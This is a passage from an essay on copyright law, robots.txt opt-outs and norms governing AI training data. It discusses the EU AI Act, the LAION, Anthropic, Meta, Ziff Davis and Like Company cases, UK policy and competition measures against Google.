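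The directive left it to rightholders to discover a breach and sue. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act, passed in 2024, added a requirement that developers of general-purpose AI models have a policy for identifying and obeying these reservations. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce this duty by fining a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

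A penalty deters a company from ignoring refusals when g < p × s, where g is the company's gain, p is the chance of being penalised and s is the size of the penalty. The fine raises s for companies that don't care what illustrators think of them. Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion would gain €15 million by ignoring refusals. The maximum fine is €300 million, so it deters the developer if the chance of receiving it is above 5%. A regulator can also raise p, because it can demand internal documents that an illustrator will never see.

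A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Cooper notes that most of the largest American and European developers have signed it and promised to obey machine-readable preferences. The promise covers crawlers that a company runs or has others run for it, but it is unclear whether it covers pages the company takes from Common Crawl. Meta refused to sign and has also made no commitment to the shared training token, which four signatories support, though the same reluctance may explain both decisions.

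Cooper says that work on this code helped prompt the IETF's AI preferences group. A statute therefore contributed to work on a voluntary standard, by giving developers a reason to want refusals they could read. An existing voluntary standard also influenced the code, since its drafters built on robots.txt.

The code does not settle which signals count. Lawenda points out that signing it does not prove compliance with copyright law, and that a rightholder may still refuse by other appropriate means. The Commission consulted on a list of recognised protocols between December 2025 and January 2026 but had not published one by October.

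### What counts as machine-readable

Robert Kneschke's case against LAION has become the main test of the EU opt-out. In 2021 LAION downloaded one of his photographs from a picture agency's website to check with software whether the caption matched the image. The agency's terms, written in ordinary language, forbade automated access. A Hamburg court ruled for LAION in 2024 under the research exception. The court also said that ordinary language might be machine-readable, though it didn't have to decide the point.

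The appeal court agreed with the result in December 2025 and held that the general mining exception also protected LAION, as Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025) explains. It reasoned that a reservation is valid only if software can interpret and act on it automatically. The court found that software could not do this with the agency's terms in 2021.

Courts elsewhere have drawn the line in different places, although the Dutch, Hungarian and Danish cases did not concern AI training:

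| Court | What the website used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, October 2024 | robots.txt naming only certain AI crawlers | Not a sufficient reservation |
| Budapest, December 2024 | robots.txt | A machine-readable objection |
| Denmark, October 2025 | A published data policy in ordinary language | Could be an appropriate reservation |
| Hamburg appeal court, December 2025 | Terms in ordinary language, judged by 2021 technology | Not machine-readable |

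The Amsterdam ruling suggests that refusing GPTBot alone may not count as refusing other developers. National statutes also differ. Lawenda reports that Polish law requires a machine-readable reservation with metadata, while the Slovak text requires no particular form.

Open Future doubts that a court would repeat the Hamburg ruling for copying done in 2025, because language models can now read a website's terms and work out what they forbid. A different decision could have large consequences, since Longpre and colleagues found that terms of service restricted far more of one training dataset than robots.txt did. LAION argued that automatic compliance still requires agreed wording, because software might misread a vague prohibition. A developer could address this by treating every doubtful sentence as a refusal, but it would then lose pages whose owners had no objection.

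Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up the case on 3 September 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026). Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December as the date of the court's decision.

### The EU's highest court

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice arose from an article published by Like Company, a Hungarian website publisher, about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Google's chatbot Gemini later summarised the article for a user. Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the summary added a 25-metre pool the article had not mentioned. Like Company sued Google over the chatbot's answers and its training.

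Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He recommended that the judges decline to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. He still considered training generally lawful under the mining exception, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he cautions that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional. The judges don't have to follow him and have yet to rule.

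His advice on chatbot answers is more favourable to publishers. A chatbot that retrieves an article may infringe the publisher's rights if it gets round an effective barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer follows the article's wording or presentation so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. Like Company's own example probably fails this test.

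Szpunar also rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave articles open have implicitly agreed to their use in chatbots. A publisher that blocks Google's crawlers may become harder to find in search, so it might know about robots.txt and object to the chatbot but still leave the file unchanged. This adds to what the survey of artists suggested about silence. For training, however, his reading of the law would permit use of a silent publisher's articles, because the mining exception applies until the publisher opts out.

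Another branch of EU law treats silence more strictly when web pages contain personal data. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, says in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that a missing robots.txt file does not amount to consent. It also advises developers to exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, including through robots.txt. But the draft doesn't make training opt-in. The board thinks developers can rarely obtain consent from everyone whose data they scrape, and expects them to rely instead on a "legitimate interest", which they must weigh against people's rights. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October.

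### Fair use in the United States

The US has no equivalent of the EU's mining exception or its opt-out. Verfassungsblog (2025) explains that training usually involves copying, which is generally unlawful unless an exemption applies. US developers rely on fair use, which courts decide case by case.

Two federal judges in California ruled within days of each other in June 2025 on whether training AI on copyrighted books is fair use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use and called it "exceedingly transformative". He also held that Anthropic could scan printed books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover building a permanent library from millions of pirated copies.

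Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion over about 482,000 pirated books, or roughly $3,100 per book before legal fees. Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. Because the case settled, no appeals court would review his ruling on training.

Anthropic paid the settlement because of how it had obtained the books, not because it had failed to ask the authors about training. If the company had bought one copy of each book at $20, it would have spent less than $10 million, and under Alsup's reasoning it could then have scanned and trained on them. A novelist who objects to training would have received the royalty on one sale, or nothing if the copy was second-hand.

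Judge Vince Chhabria was more sympathetic to authors in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the case that Sarah Silverman and others lost mainly for lack of evidence. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected that theory, comparing it to complaining that teaching children to write well would create too many competitors.

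Neither decision binds other judges, and copyright owners had filed about fifty suits against AI companies by September 2025. A developer can't yet be sure it may train on a book without permission, so it has some reason to buy a licence. If higher courts agree with Alsup, that reason will mostly disappear for books the developer can buy.

### Robots.txt as a "keep off the grass" sign

Ziff Davis, which publishes Mashable and other websites, tried to give robots.txt legal force under existing US law. According to Courthouse News, it alleged that GPTBot's activity rose on some of its sites after it had refused the crawler. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and Ziff Davis argued that robots.txt was such a measure.

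Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim by Ziff Davis against OpenAI in December 2025, finding that Ziff Davis had at most accused OpenAI of disregarding instructions (*Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, Eric Goldman's blog). He compared robots.txt to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass, which doesn't control access to a lawn. A crawler needs no password or special process to get past robots.txt.

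Ziff Davis asked to revise its complaint. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, records that the new allegations concerned industry practice, OpenAI's understanding of robots.txt and changes it had made to GPTBot. Ziff Davis was in effect offering evidence of a norm. Stein refused permission because the revisions would be futile, according to MLex's *Ziff Davis denied another chance in US copyright case against OpenAI* (2025). Under his reasoning, a request does not become a technical barrier to access even if the whole industry has always honoured it.

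This was one trial judge's ruling on one claim, and it did not decide whether OpenAI's training was fair use. Ziff Davis could continue with other claims, including one over copying in ChatGPT's answers. Barry Sookman (2025) reports on his blog that the court also rejected a claim for unjust enrichment from training because federal copyright law overrides it. That makes it harder for makers to rely on state law instead.

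A login page or a CAPTCHA is more likely to count as an access control, because a crawler has to do something to get past it. The law may therefore encourage sites to replace requests with barriers, which also keep out archives and researchers.

US law can hold a company to its own promise. In 2012 Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges that it had misled Safari users about tracking. A developer that promised to obey robots.txt and secretly ignored it could face a similar charge, even though no statute requires it to obey. But a company can avoid this risk by promising less, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT-User.

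### Britain, and Google's power over publishers

British law is stricter than EU law on paper, because its exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed an EU-style exception that would allow commercial training unless rights holders opted out. Only 3% of people who answered its online consultation supported that option, while 88% wanted developers to need a licence in every case. In March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

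A strict rule has limited effect if developers train elsewhere. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training had happened in Britain. In November 2025 the High Court held that the finished model was not an infringing copy, since it did not store Getty's pictures. The AI Act tries to avoid this problem by applying its duties to models sold in the EU, wherever developers trained them.

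Competition law addresses a different weakness. Szpunar argued that his approach would give publishers strong bargaining power because chatbots need news. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, replies that bargaining power depends on what each side loses without a deal. A publisher that refuses Google may lose much of its audience, whereas Google can use another publisher's article. Schrepel counted 34 statements about the market in the opinion, 18 of them unsourced, and found no reference to the five competition authorities that had examined dealings between Google and the press.

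France's competition authority fined Google €250 million in March 2024 for breaking commitments to publishers. Among other things, Google had used their articles for its chatbot without telling them, and at first gave them no way to refuse without affecting how they appeared in its other services. The European Commission opened an investigation of Google's use of publishers' content for AI in December 2025. In January 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of its AI summaries while remaining in search.

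Such measures would help publishers who stay silent because they fear losing readers. They make refusing less risky, which a fine for ignoring refusals does not do. They would help novelists and illustrators without their own websites less.

### Does law weaken norms?

Oliar and Sprigman suggest that comedians' norms may have developed as they did because the law left joke theft effectively unregulated. If so, a strong law on AI training might prevent makers from developing their own rules. Fan fiction fits this account because its writers, whose copyright is uncertain, enforce credit among themselves. Robots.txt also fits, since crawler operators adopted it without a statute.

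Other cases show that weak law is not enough to produce an effective norm. Neither vaudeville comedians nor American dress designers had effective legal protection, yet copying was common in both trades, and the dress designers who objected relied on an organised boycott. Oliar and Sprigman also credit easier detection of copying and the rising value of original jokes, so their account does not predict that makers will develop an effective norm if legislators stay away.

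The opposite claim, that strengthening the law weakens an existing norm, has some experimental support outside copyright. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents sometimes collected their children late. Six of the centres introduced a small fine. The number of late parents at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, but came to regard lateness as something they could buy.

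A levy on training could have the same effect. A developer that pays can say it has met its obligations, and its customers may stop asking whether it respects refusals. Pasquale and Sun would keep a limited opt-out beside their levy, which only partly solves the problem. But the parents knew the teachers, while most developers have never met the people whose work they train on, so they probably feel less guilt for a payment to remove. People also read a large penalty for breaking a rule differently from a small fee, although a company may still treat it as a cost.

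So far, law has shown little sign of crowding out norms in AI training. After the AO3 scrape, fans' anger and legal notices reinforced each other, and lawsuits gave Meta's critics evidence they could not have obtained by asking. In Europe, a legal duty helped start work on voluntary signals. These are only a few cases with no comparison group, and law could still weaken norms in less visible ways. For example, if the Commission publishes a list of recognised signals, developers may feel free to ignore a clear refusal written in any other form.

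Oliar and Sprigman also think the case for legislation is stronger where people are seriously dissatisfied with the informal arrangements. They saw little reason to think comedians' norms were failing. Most of the artists who learned about robots.txt from Liu and colleagues' survey did not trust AI companies to obey it. Even allowing for the survey's bias towards worried artists, the case for law by this standard is stronger for AI training than it was for stand-up.

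A negotiated contract can be an alternative to both informal norms and a new statute. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how Hollywood's writers won terms on AI through negotiation, using their position as authors under copyright. The writers wanted to use AI tools themselves without letting studios replace them with AI, and a contract could draw that line more flexibly than a court. But they still had the support of existing law, since labour law let them strike together and courts could enforce the agreement. The 2023 contract did not settle whether studios could train AI on the writers' scripts, and the union only reserved the right to argue that studios could not.

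### Poor defaults and large companies

Law can also fix a rule in place too early. EU legislators adopted the mining exception in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT, and allowed mining by default. Illustrators who would prefer opt-in must now persuade legislators to change a directive that developers rely on. A norm can change faster. Within days of a public campaign, the FuckJerry account went from taking jokes freely to promising to ask first. But it could have reversed that promise just as quickly, and a developer could do the same.

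Another objection is that legal duties favour companies that can afford lawyers, which is a serious problem for opt-in. If each licence took $5,000 of legal work, agreements with 10,000 small publishers would cost $50 million before any publisher was paid. A large developer could afford that, but a university spin-off probably could not. Obeying a standard signal is much cheaper because the crawler only has to read a file.

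Even that duty might protect established companies. Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* warns that turning robots.txt into a legal barrier would create "accidental monopolies". Zyte has an interest in the outcome because it sells scraping services, but the concern is reasonable. Older developers may keep pages they collected before anyone refused, while a new developer has to start with whatever is still open. Many sites also refuse crawlers they don't know but admit Google because they need the visitors it sends. If the law made those refusals binding, a new search engine would have to ask each site for access that Google already has.
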